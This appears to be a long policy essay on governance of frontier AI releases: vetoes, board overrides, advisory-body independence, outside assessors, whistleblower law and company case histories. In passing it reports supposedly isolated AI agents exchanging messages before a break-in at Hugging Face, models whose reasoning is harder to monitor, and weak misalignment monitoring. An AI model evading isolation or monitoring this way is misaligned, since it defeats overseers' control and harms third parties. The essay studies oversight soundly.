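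Suppose the adviser in the example has a veto but time to review only 600 of the 1,000 releases, chosen at random. If the other 400 go ahead, the adviser stops 24 unsafe releases and 26 get out. If the company must hold the 400 instead, it holds back 20 more unsafe releases and 380 safe ones. Holding them is worthwhile only if an unsafe release is at least 19 times as bad as a needless delay. Among the most capable models, where perhaps one release in five is unsafe, 4 times as bad would be enough. It therefore makes sense to hold those models until someone has reviewed them and to let minor releases go ahead.

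The default also affects how people behave. If the reviewer's silence means release, the developer gains by handing over test results late, whereas a hold by default lets the reviewer block a product without ever explaining why. One remedy is to start the review period only when the developer has supplied everything the reviewer needs, and to let the hold lapse unless the reviewer then states what remains to be checked.

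The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed legislation with a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which the responsible agency could extend. A shorter hold is easier to justify, but only if it gives testers enough time to find the danger. If a two-week delay does a quarter as much harm as an eight-week one, the ratio of the harm prevented to the harm from delay is four times as high, so more warnings are worth obeying. An extendable hold gives testers more time, but it risks becoming permanent because an agency is more likely to be blamed for a disaster than for a useful product that was never released. Requiring more people to agree to each extension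 would reduce that risk.

### Reasons, overrides and emergencies

A veto-holder who must give written reasons has to identify the evidence and explain what would change the decision. The developer can then fix the problem, and a higher body can judge whether the objection was sound. Anyone who overrules the veto should also have to give written reasons. Reasons are easier to check if they refer to a standard set in advance. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* includes such a standard in its minimum requirements for a regime that can block releases.

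Written reasons can become a formality, especially if the writers expect a court to read them. Zvi points out that Anthropic already has a framework for California's law and a separate policy of its own, and worries that companies will prepare one submission for the law and another that reflects what they really think. A full account that only the board and the regulator can read may be more candid than a public one, but outsiders cannot check it.

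Someone also has to be able to correct a mistaken veto. If the chief executive can overrule it alone, the veto is only advice with an extra procedural step. If nobody can, all 95 flagged safe releases stay blocked. Letting a board overrule the veto is a compromise, and the result depends heavily on how many votes are required. Suppose five directors review each of the 135 blocked releases, and each director independently votes to overrule the veto in 70% of the safe cases and 30% of the unsafe ones.

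| Votes needed to overrule | Safe releases freed, out of 95 | Unsafe releases let through, out of 40 | Ratios of A to R for which this rule is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 80 | 6.5 | 1 to 5.5 |
| 4 of 5 | 50 | 1.2 | 5.5 to 30 |
| 5 of 5 | 16 | 0.1 | 30 to 164 |

With the public's ratio of 50 from the earlier example, the board should have to be unanimous to approve a release. But unanimity protects the public only if the directors think for themselves. If they all rely on the chief executive's briefing and always vote alike, the board will let through 12 of the 40 unsafe releases, the same as a single director would.

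In an emergency, when a model is already doing damage, one person should be able to stop it at once, and others should have to confirm that decision within days. The AI Kill Switch Act would be slower, because it would give companies 15 days to report an incident and require the department to consult other officials before issuing an order. By then, a group of AI agents attacking other computers could have done most of its harm.

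In other emergencies, defenders may urgently need a blocked model, perhaps to find the software flaw that criminals are using to attack hospitals. A narrow exception could give a few of them access for a short time. But if the company can declare the emergency itself, it may soon do so for commercial reasons, such as a rival's product launch. Someone who gains nothing from the release should make that decision instead.

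### Who gets the job

Giving an adviser a veto may change who gets the job. A chief executive who tolerates a brilliant and stubborn critic in an advisory post might prefer someone more accommodating once the post can stop a launch. The fair comparison is therefore between the current adviser without a veto and the person likely to be appointed with one. An expert who spots problems and has to persuade others to act on them could well protect the public better than someone with a veto who misses them.

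Suppose the present adviser flags 40 unsafe releases and persuades the chief executive to stop 20 of them. A successor with a veto who spots only 15 could stop all 15, but the public would still be less safe. The change would reduce the number of unsafe releases only if the successor spotted more than 20, half as many as the present adviser flags.

This is a strong objection to giving a veto to someone the chief executive appoints. It is weaker if the board must approve the appointment, as Caputo recommended for OpenAI's safety advisers. A company can also give the veto to a body separate from the advisers, roughly as OpenAI does with its board committee and advisory group. That committee needs to hear the advisers' objections directly, or the chief executive can weaken the veto by appointing advisers who raise none. A veto might also help a company recruit capable advisers, since some will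 not take a safety job without any power.

### Deadlock

Several vetoes can stop an organisation from acting at all. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis analysed governments as sets of actors who must all agree before policy can change. Adding another such actor makes change harder if the new actor rejects something the others would all have accepted, and otherwise makes no difference.

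Suppose a chief executive will accept up to six weeks of further testing and a safety officer insists on at least four, so they can agree on five. If a trust must also agree, it makes no difference when it insists on at least three weeks, but when it insists on at least eight, no plan is acceptable to all three.

The effect of a veto depends on what happens when people fail to agree. Deadlock keeps a new model from being released, which is costly but usually safe, but it also keeps an existing model on the market. Requiring two officers to agree on every decision therefore makes a dangerous model harder to release but also harder to withdraw. It would be better to require both officers' consent for a release and let either of them order a withdrawal. Similarly, if everyone must agree to relax a safety rule, tightening it should not require everyone's agreement.

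Even when vetoes don't cause deadlock, each additional one does less good. In the 1,000-release example, a second veto-holder who is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors stops 8 of the 10 remaining unsafe releases but delays about 86 more safe ones. Adding that veto is justified only if an unsafe release is at least 11 times as harmful as delaying a safe one. A third veto-holder stops fewer than two more unsafe releases and delays another 77 safe ones, so the harm must be at least 48 times as great.

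### The incentive not to declare a threshold

An automatic veto depends on someone declaring that a model has crossed the threshold, and the people who make that judgement may want to avoid the consequences. Anthropic used this argument in February 2026 when it replaced the version of its policy that committed it to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports the company's argument that it had an incentive not to declare a higher capability threshold crossed, because doing so would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause. Outsiders could then get a misleading picture of the risk.

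Companies do not always give in to this incentive. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical even though its own rules called for a halt in development at that level. This is only one case, and the delay lasted weeks. A company facing a year without its best product might interpret the same test results differently.

Williams and Freund thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A report that admits high risk and justifies deployment anyway will not cause the outcry that a broken promise would. They still came to prefer an honest policy to a commitment the company would not keep, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

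Anthropic's argument seems to support changing who declares that a model has crossed the threshold more than it supports giving up the veto. Outside evaluators with access to the model lose no revenue when they report that it is dangerous, although they may worry about losing access. Milder consequences would also help. Williams and Freund suggest requiring board approval to deploy models above a certain capability level, and staff would have less reason to hide a result that leads to a board meeting than one that stops the company's main project.

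### Vetoes held by the government

Two proposals in the US Congress would give the government a veto over frontier models. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system that requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is at an earlier stage, with an outline published on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2. Jacobs describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

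Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the two bills with a revised FRONTIER Act, which would also let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as public use, while the other two bills rely on independent verification organisations. The commerce secretary could block a release, and CAISI could require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. Until then, the government could respond to an obvious crisis but would have no routine review to find less obvious dangers.

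None of these bills was law by December 4, and any that does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January will have to start again. The next Congress will be more favourable. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. But President Trump has resisted anything that could slow the industry, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats. So far the administration has relied on a voluntary accord that the heads of six large technology companies signed in September.

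A government veto protects the public only if the official who holds it weighs the risks and benefits of a release as the public would. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump sees the industry as critical to global competition and as an engine for the stock market. A commerce secretary who shares that view, and whom the president can dismiss, might have the power to block a release and almost never use it. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would instead let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a product if an independent verifier found it too dangerous to release. A court would probably be slower than a cabinet secretary, but no single official's reluctance could prevent the case from being heard.

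## What makes an advisory body independent and informed

A commerce secretary whom the president can dismiss, or a safety adviser whom a chief executive can replace, may judge a model correctly but keep quiet to stay in the job. A good adviser needs job security, access to the test results, and a way of getting a warning to someone who will act on it. It is hard for an adviser to be both independent and informed, because the people who know most about a model usually work for the company that built it.

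### Appointment and removal

A chief executive can appoint an accommodating adviser whose competence nobody can fault. Suppose three candidates are equally good at telling safe releases from unsafe ones and differ only in strictness. The strictest would approve 90% of safe releases and 20% of unsafe ones, the next 95% and 32%, and the most lenient 98% and 47%. Choosing the most lenient over the strictest would more than double the unsafe releases the adviser approves.

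If OpenAI's board had to ratify appointments to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), as Caputo proposed, it could turn down the most lenient candidate. But the chief executive would still propose the candidates, so a board that wanted a stricter group might have to find its own.

Caputo's proposal borrows from independent government agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose leaders serve staggered 14-year terms and can be dismissed only for cause. The SAG's members serve for one year. If all five members of a group have one-year terms, a chief executive can replace the whole group within a year without dismissing anyone. If they have five-year terms, one of which ends each year, replacing a majority takes between two and three years. Caputo also noted that yearly rotation leaves a group little time to build a memory of its own decisions, such as which past warnings turned out to be right.

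Protecting advisers from removal also protects those who are lazy or out of date. Fourteen years of protection would be far too long in a field where an expert's knowledge can become outdated in two. A company could instead allow dismissal for misconduct or neglect of the work, but never for a recommendation. Someone other than the chief executive would then have to judge whether the stated reason for a dismissal is the real one.

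### Pay, budget and staff

An adviser whom nobody can dismiss may still lose money by objecting. If an adviser owns $5 million of the company's shares and expects a delayed launch to cut their price by 2%, objecting costs $100,000 on paper. The shares would also fall after a disaster, so owning them gives the adviser some reason for caution, but only as much as the company has. In the earlier example, where an unsafe release did $500 million of damage and the company paid $50 million of it, an adviser who thought only of the share price would ignore the other $450 million. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust avoid this problem by having no stake in the company. An internal safety group can't easily do the same, because AI companies usually pay their staff partly in shares.

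The body's budget also matters, because a chief executive who cannot remove a critic may be able to cut the critic's staff. Caputo suggested giving OpenAI's safety groups reserved funding that would not depend on the company's continued growth. The Federal Reserve similarly funds itself from interest on government securities, so it does not need Congress to appropriate money. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, through a trust that receives several years' money in advance. Meta could still punish the board for a decision by refusing the next payment, but the board would not lose the money until long afterward.

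Members also need enough time. The AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, had two official meetings a year. A board that meets so rarely can discuss general policy, but it can't check a safeguards report in the week before a launch. Without staff of its own, it has to rely on the company's summary.

### Getting evidence past the people under review

Managers tend to report too favourably on their own projects, and readers can miss a bad result buried in a long document. In the arrangement Caputo examined, staff who ran the tests reported to the SAG, which could decide that a risk they had found was not a real problem and recommend doing nothing about it.

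Each manager who screens warnings before they reach the board stops some of them. Suppose engineers spot 40 unsafe releases and report each one through two managers, who each forward 80% of the warnings they receive. The board learns of about 26 releases. If the engineers take half of the blocked warnings straight to the board, it learns of about 33. It will also receive more false alarms, since managers block some warnings for good reason, so a direct line works best if the board has someone to sort through the warnings.

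Many companies outside AI use the "three lines of defence". In an AI company, the first line would be the research and product teams, who manage the risks of their own work. The second would be specialists in risk, security and compliance, who set the methods for managing risk and challenge the teams that use them. The third would be internal audit, which checks whether everyone else is doing their job. Internal audit reports to the board, which should appoint its head and set that person's pay. Some banks give their risk officers similar access to the board.

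The SAG does mostly second-line work. Internal auditors would check whether the SAG had received every relevant result, whether the tests in the report had taken place, and whether the promised safeguards were still running a month after launch. They could also hear from staff who do not trust their own managers. They would not second-guess the safety team's conclusions about whether a model is safe to release, so their work should discourage effort much less than the interventions in Aghion and Tirole's model.

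Auditing has limits too. Auditors may correctly find that everyone carried out the approved test even if that test misses a dangerous capability. People who understand AI evaluations well enough to audit them are also scarce, and the company has to hire them. Each line may relax because it expects the others to be careful, as the two judges in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy do.

### Ethics boards inside and outside the company

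An ethics board can take on wider questions than a release group, such as which research to pursue, which partners to accept and how to interpret the company's stated principles. If its members are employees, they hear a lot from colleagues, but management can dismiss them or close the board. A board set up as a separate legal entity is more difficult to silence, but it has to work harder to find out what the company is doing.

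Separation alone gives such a board no power. A company can sign a contract to follow the board's decisions, but if it breaks the contract, a court might only make it pay compensation, which doesn't stop a release. Rights attached to a special class of shares, such as the shares that let Anthropic's trust elect directors, are usually easier to enforce.

A board with no enforceable rights can still embarrass the company by resigning. In 2022, nine of the 11 members of Axon's advisory board resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Members can make this protest only once, and it removes the people most willing to object. Badly chosen members can also end a board before it does any work. Google closed an outside AI ethics council in 2019, one week after announcing it, following protests about two appointees.

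Caputo's design makes an advisory group harder to control, internal audit makes its information more reliable, and an outside board brings in people whose careers do not depend on the company. A company could combine all three, and Caputo thought independence was necessary both among the working teams and at board level. An independent board will not learn much from a safety team that the chief executive controls, and an independent team needs someone above the chief executive to report to.

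### The Safety and Security Committee in late 2026

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt releases, so it has more power than an adviser, but it needs the same protections and information as an adviser does. It had four members in November 2025 (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Zico Kolter, the chair, sat only on the nonprofit foundation's board. The other three, including retired general Paul Nakasone, also sat on the corporation's board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had left the committee in 2024. Kolter can attend all meetings of the corporate board and see the information it receives about safety decisions.

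Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that Kolter was still the only person who sat on one board but not the other. The directors who approve the corporation's business plans therefore largely oversee its safety as well. They have a legal duty to ignore shareholders' interests in safety decisions, but it is hard to set aside their hopes for the business when they meet about safety. The overlap also has advantages, because directors who sit on both boards learn of the company's plans early and can act on the committee's findings without persuading a second group.

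In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added David Vélez, who runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, to both boards. Not For Private Gain objects that both companies are significant customers of OpenAI. How this would bias them is unclear, because a bank wants capable models at a good price but also has a lot to lose from a model that helps thieves.

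The lack of staff looks like a bigger weakness than the overlap. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence as of September that the foundation had any dedicated staff for overseeing the corporation, though it had hired people to make grants. The foundation also had no chief executive. The corporation must supply it with people and resources at no charge, but the agreement specifying how much is not public. Staff on loan from the corporation would also be checking managers they might soon work for again. The foundation could afford to hire its own staff, since its stake in OpenAI is worth close to $200 billion.

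The break-in at Hugging Face shows why the committee needs its own information. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI employees noticed as early as May that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages. On June 27 the staff handling suspicious activity linked it to the evaluation but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier signs. A written list of events that staff must report to the committee within a day would take the decision to inform it away from managers who may not see, or want to see, what the events mean.

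On September 9 Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems act as people intend. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the corporate board. This appears to meet a condition of the 2025 restructuring, which gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who serves only on the foundation's board. If the SSC's membership is otherwise unchanged since O'Brien's article, two of its five members now have no vote on the corporate board, and a majority would still need at least one member who votes on both boards.

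Christiano can understand technical reports without help and is openly worried about the risks of AI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and warned that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. A chief executive who wanted a compliant adviser would probably not have chosen someone with these views. Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and has agreed to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations there. This avoids a conflict of interest, but the government loses an expert's help with evaluations.

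OpenAI believes all this strengthens its oversight. In its announcement, the foundation welcomed people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and Christiano was encouraged by how seriously the committee, the board and the leadership took the risks. Kolter has testified that management did not resist when the committee asked for delays. That is good evidence that the committee can work with managers who are willing to listen, but it is harder to judge how it would fare against managers determined to launch. Christiano wants the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, and the committee could help by publishing how many staff it has and when it has intervened.

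### When safety staff object

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Financial Express, OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI also said that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed an employee for raising them.

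The researchers wrote an open letter to OpenAI's directors, the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied mishandling sensitive information or telling The Information, a news site, about new model designs that make an AI system's reasoning harder to monitor. According to the letter, Korbak had spoken to outside evaluators to build trust during the Hugging Face investigation and believed company policy allowed it. The researchers also wrote that Balesni's efforts to keep advanced models monitorable took a lot of contact with outsiders, and that Balesni had consulted managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

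In Wang's account, the reason OpenAI gave was access to an executive's email inbox. Wang says the access had been granted for recruiting, and describes asking the IT team to remove it and telling the executive immediately after opening a sensitive message by mistake.

Outsiders can't tell who is right because OpenAI has not published its investigation. Either way, the dismissals may discourage other staff from talking to evaluators. The letter describes former colleagues as afraid to speak and unsure what they may discuss with outside experts. An employee who can't tell whether three people lost their jobs for mishandling information or for talking to evaluators will find it safest to avoid evaluators. Clear written rules on what staff may share would help, as would a review of such dismissals by someone outside management, who could keep the details private and report only whether the stated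 reason was genuine.

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lists retaliation and intentional violations of its AI safety policies among the misconduct employees can report. An employee could report a colleague who knowingly skips a required test, but a researcher who thinks the test is too weak has no violation to report. That researcher needs a different protection, such as the right to attach a dissenting opinion to the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and have the chief executive and the Safety and Security Committee read it.

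### Outside reviewers as advisers

Unlike employees, outside reviewers do not depend on the chief executive for promotion, and OpenAI describes their work as protection against "self-confirmation". But they are less informed than employees because they see only what the company lets them see.

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of their training or the safeguards around them. But METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. METR also saw non-public examples that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

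Knowing that a report has gaps helps readers judge it, which is a reason to let reviewers disclose that something is missing even when they can't reveal what it is. Suppose one report in five contains seriously bad evidence, and companies remove material from 60% of those reports and from 20% of the others. A reader who learns that material was removed should raise the probability of bad evidence from 20% to 43%, and one who learns that nothing was removed should lower it to 11%. If the reviewer has to keep the gaps secret, the reader's estimate stays at 20%.

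In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the most detailed terms for the four embedded assessors that the company announced in November.

| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
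| Access | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and employees whom OpenAI has approved | A handful of models and selected evaluations; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Redaction | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | Nothing from talks with employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
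| What the assessor may disclose about these limits | How redactions and refusals to confirm affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

The right to describe the limits is valuable, and so is Transluce's ability to bypass management by taking disputes to the SSC. The SSC will also receive the full, unredacted findings, so it will learn if Transluce finds something alarming in a model that OpenAI has not released, even though the public won't. The committee then needs the time and staff to read the findings and act on them. Transluce is also taking no payment from OpenAI apart from computing and workspace.

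Critics point out how much OpenAI still controls. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over what assessors examine. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects in an NPR story carried by MPR News that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, and few employees are likely to make such an approach after the October dismissals.

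OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessment, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. It is normal security practice for a company to approve visitors who will work inside its systems, and a company can reasonably refuse to publish details that would help someone steal a model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are useful when researchers move between AI companies and the groups that assess them. But Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, so Altman has not yet kept his promise.

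The timing of publication also matters. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI, in its principles for assessors, asks for time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is sensible for a security flaw, since early publication would help attackers, but it could also keep customers from learning that the company's tests are poor until after a launch.

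A narrow assignment can limit an assessor as much as redaction does. METR may choose its own priorities, but only within one large training run, a narrower scope than it had proposed. Zvi, on the blog thezvi, notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as an internal audit team would. Assessors can also be short of time. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

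### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring the three lines of defence. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security commits them to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The four responsibilities are to oversee how the company handles the risk, to manage the risk, to support and monitor that work, and to give the board or another independent body assurance that the work is adequate. Signatories must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people who hold these responsibilities.

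The code goes further on independence than most companies' own policies. A company can satisfy the commitment on responsibilities partly by giving the support and monitoring role to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. From October 2024, Anthropic's chief science officer was also its main risk officer. That arrangement would fit this description poorly, although Anthropic could give the EU role to someone else. The code also asks signatories to tell workers about the whistleblower policy every year, not to retaliate against those who use it, and to give risk staff enough independence to make unbiased assessments.

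California's SB 53, the law behind OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, leaves more to the companies. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework that covers, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure they carry it out. They must then follow it or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require companies to have an advisory body, or protect the members of one if it exists. A company could comply even if its chief executive appointed every reviewer.

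SB 53 is stronger on whistleblowing. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and report disclosures to officers and directors at least every quarter, so an engineer's concerns can reach the board without going through a manager. If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

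The law protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate the problem. It does not list outside evaluators, so an employee who takes a concern to METR or Apollo may have less legal protection than one who takes it to the attorney general, even if the evaluator would understand the problem sooner.

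## What the record in AI companies shows

Only a handful of public cases show what technology companies do with advice. In some, the company bypassed or overruled its reviewers. In others, the reviewing body fell apart, and in a few, the company slowed down or held a product back. The warning before the break-in at Hugging Face apparently never reached anyone with the authority to act on it.

### Reviews that companies bypassed or overruled

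In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review advanced models before release. Microsoft says they agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. They put GPT-4 through this process, but in late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of it in India through the Bing search engine before the board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who used to work on AI safety at OpenAI, testified about this in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

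The board gave no advice on the Indian test, because Microsoft did not wait for it. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI agreed to the test. Campbell did not think this model posed a huge risk, and no serious harm seems to have followed. But Campbell objected that the companies needed to set a strong precedent, so that people could rely on the process once models became more powerful. The apparent lack of harm does not weaken that argument, because the point of reviewing every model is to find out which ones are dangerous. A company that skips the review whenever it expects a model to be safe is relying on its own first guess.

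*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an account by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, in which Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the Indian test either. That winter he told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" changes to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. If Hagey's account is right, the reviewers had withheld approval from the other two changes, and the directors, who could have supported them, believed all three had been approved.

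At the trial, Musk's lawyers alleged another bypass, in which Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Piedmont Exedra reported the testimony of David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom the lawyers had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Asked to assume that the allegation was true, Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the jury ruled in OpenAI's favour in May. The suit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle whether anyone skipped a review. Schizer's principle is sound whatever the facts were, because luck can make a decision turn out well or badly whether or not the decision-maker followed good advice.

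In spring 2022, Axon asked its AI ethics board about a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers, and the board voted 8 to 4 against it. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, that May, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings, a much broader use than the one the board had rejected. Board members objected publicly, and Smith put the project on hold within days, but nine members still resigned.

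The company therefore ended up roughly where the board's majority had wanted it, but only after a public row in which it lost most of its advisers. That outcome does not show that the majority was right about the police trial. Officers might have used a drone where they would otherwise have fired a gun, but a weapon fired from a distance might also have made force too easy to use. The trial did not go ahead, so it produced no evidence for either view.

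OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode" in ChatGPT may be another example of overruled advice, though the evidence is weak. Altman announced in October 2025 that verified adults would get access to erotic content. *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026), a secondhand account, reports that the company's advisory council on well-being unanimously warned against launching it. OpenAI delayed the feature and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, so even if the company at first overruled the council, it never carried out the plan.

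It is harder to establish why OpenAI shelved adult mode. gentic.news' *OpenAI Shelves 'Adult Mode' Chatbot Indefinitely, Citing Safety Risks and Strategic Refocus* mentions worries among staff and investors about minors and unhealthy attachment, but also the difficulty of filtering out illegal content and a shift towards productivity tools. The council may have been the deciding factor, but OpenAI might have dropped the feature for business reasons even if the council had never met.

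### A council and a board that fell apart

Google closed its external AI council before its first meeting, so the company never had to decide whether to follow the council's advice. Google had announced in March 2019 that eight outsiders would meet four times that year to advise on questions such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements about transgender people and immigration. Critics also objected to a member who ran a drone company, and another member withdrew before Google closed the council.

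The case shows that an advisory body needs more than management's support to survive, but not whether Google would have listened to the council. The council was meant to include a range of political views, which might have made its members less likely to make the same mistakes, but the people whose work it would have judged did not accept some of those members as judges. Google could perhaps have avoided this by consulting its staff before announcing the names.

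OpenAI's board had far more power than Google's council, and on November 17, 2023, it used that power to dismiss Altman as chief executive. It acted partly on advice from senior executives who had brought their worries to the board. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, testified that the board was concerned about lies and resistance to oversight. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said the directors seriously doubted that they could believe what Altman told them.

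Altman was back within five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had feared the staff would leave "en masse" and that he had helped Altman return. McCauley and Toner left the board. Campbell, who was still at OpenAI, worried that the new directors did not have the same experience with safety.

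In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority over who ran OpenAI, and the employees and Microsoft together had real authority. The board may still have been right about Altman, since staff and investors can defeat a sound decision that threatens their jobs or money. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct did not make removal necessary. These findings weaken the case as evidence about safety advice, but trust and safety are hard to separate here because some of what Altman reportedly failed to tell the directors concerned safety reviews.

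The board also did little to explain the dismissal. Nadella testified that the directors never gave a reason, and guessed that the cause was jealousy or poor communication. A detailed account might not have won over employees whose livelihoods depended on the company, but without one they had little reason to side with the board against a popular chief executive.

Dismissal is also a drastic remedy. If a board's only effective response to a bypassed review is to remove the chief executive, it will probably put up with several bypassed reviews first. Holding back one model for a month puts much less at stake for staff, so they are less likely to revolt over it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) now has the power to hold back a model.

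### Delays and a withheld model

The SSC has used that power. In May 2026 its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk case that the committee had formally requested a delay to a model twice, according to a trial transcript that Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes. Kolter added that the committee had "many other times" asked for information before its final review, and that these requests had also caused delays. All of these delays came before the delay to GPT-6 Astra that August.

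Requesting more information, such as another test result, is an easy way for part-time directors on a committee to delay a model's release without having to decide that the model is unsafe or confront anyone. But such a delay leaves no formal objection on record, so later directors cannot check how often the committee's doubts were justified.

Management complied with both formal requests without resisting, but two requests are a small sample. Managers who resisted half of all such requests would still comply with two in a row a quarter of the time. The committee may also have chosen to ask when it expected managers to agree. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the requests concerned or what the committee was worried about, so outsiders can't judge whether the delays were needed.

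Much more is public about the delay to Astra. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cybersecurity capability. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. OpenAI also told the government. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official described this as voluntary, which suggests that the government did not order the delay.

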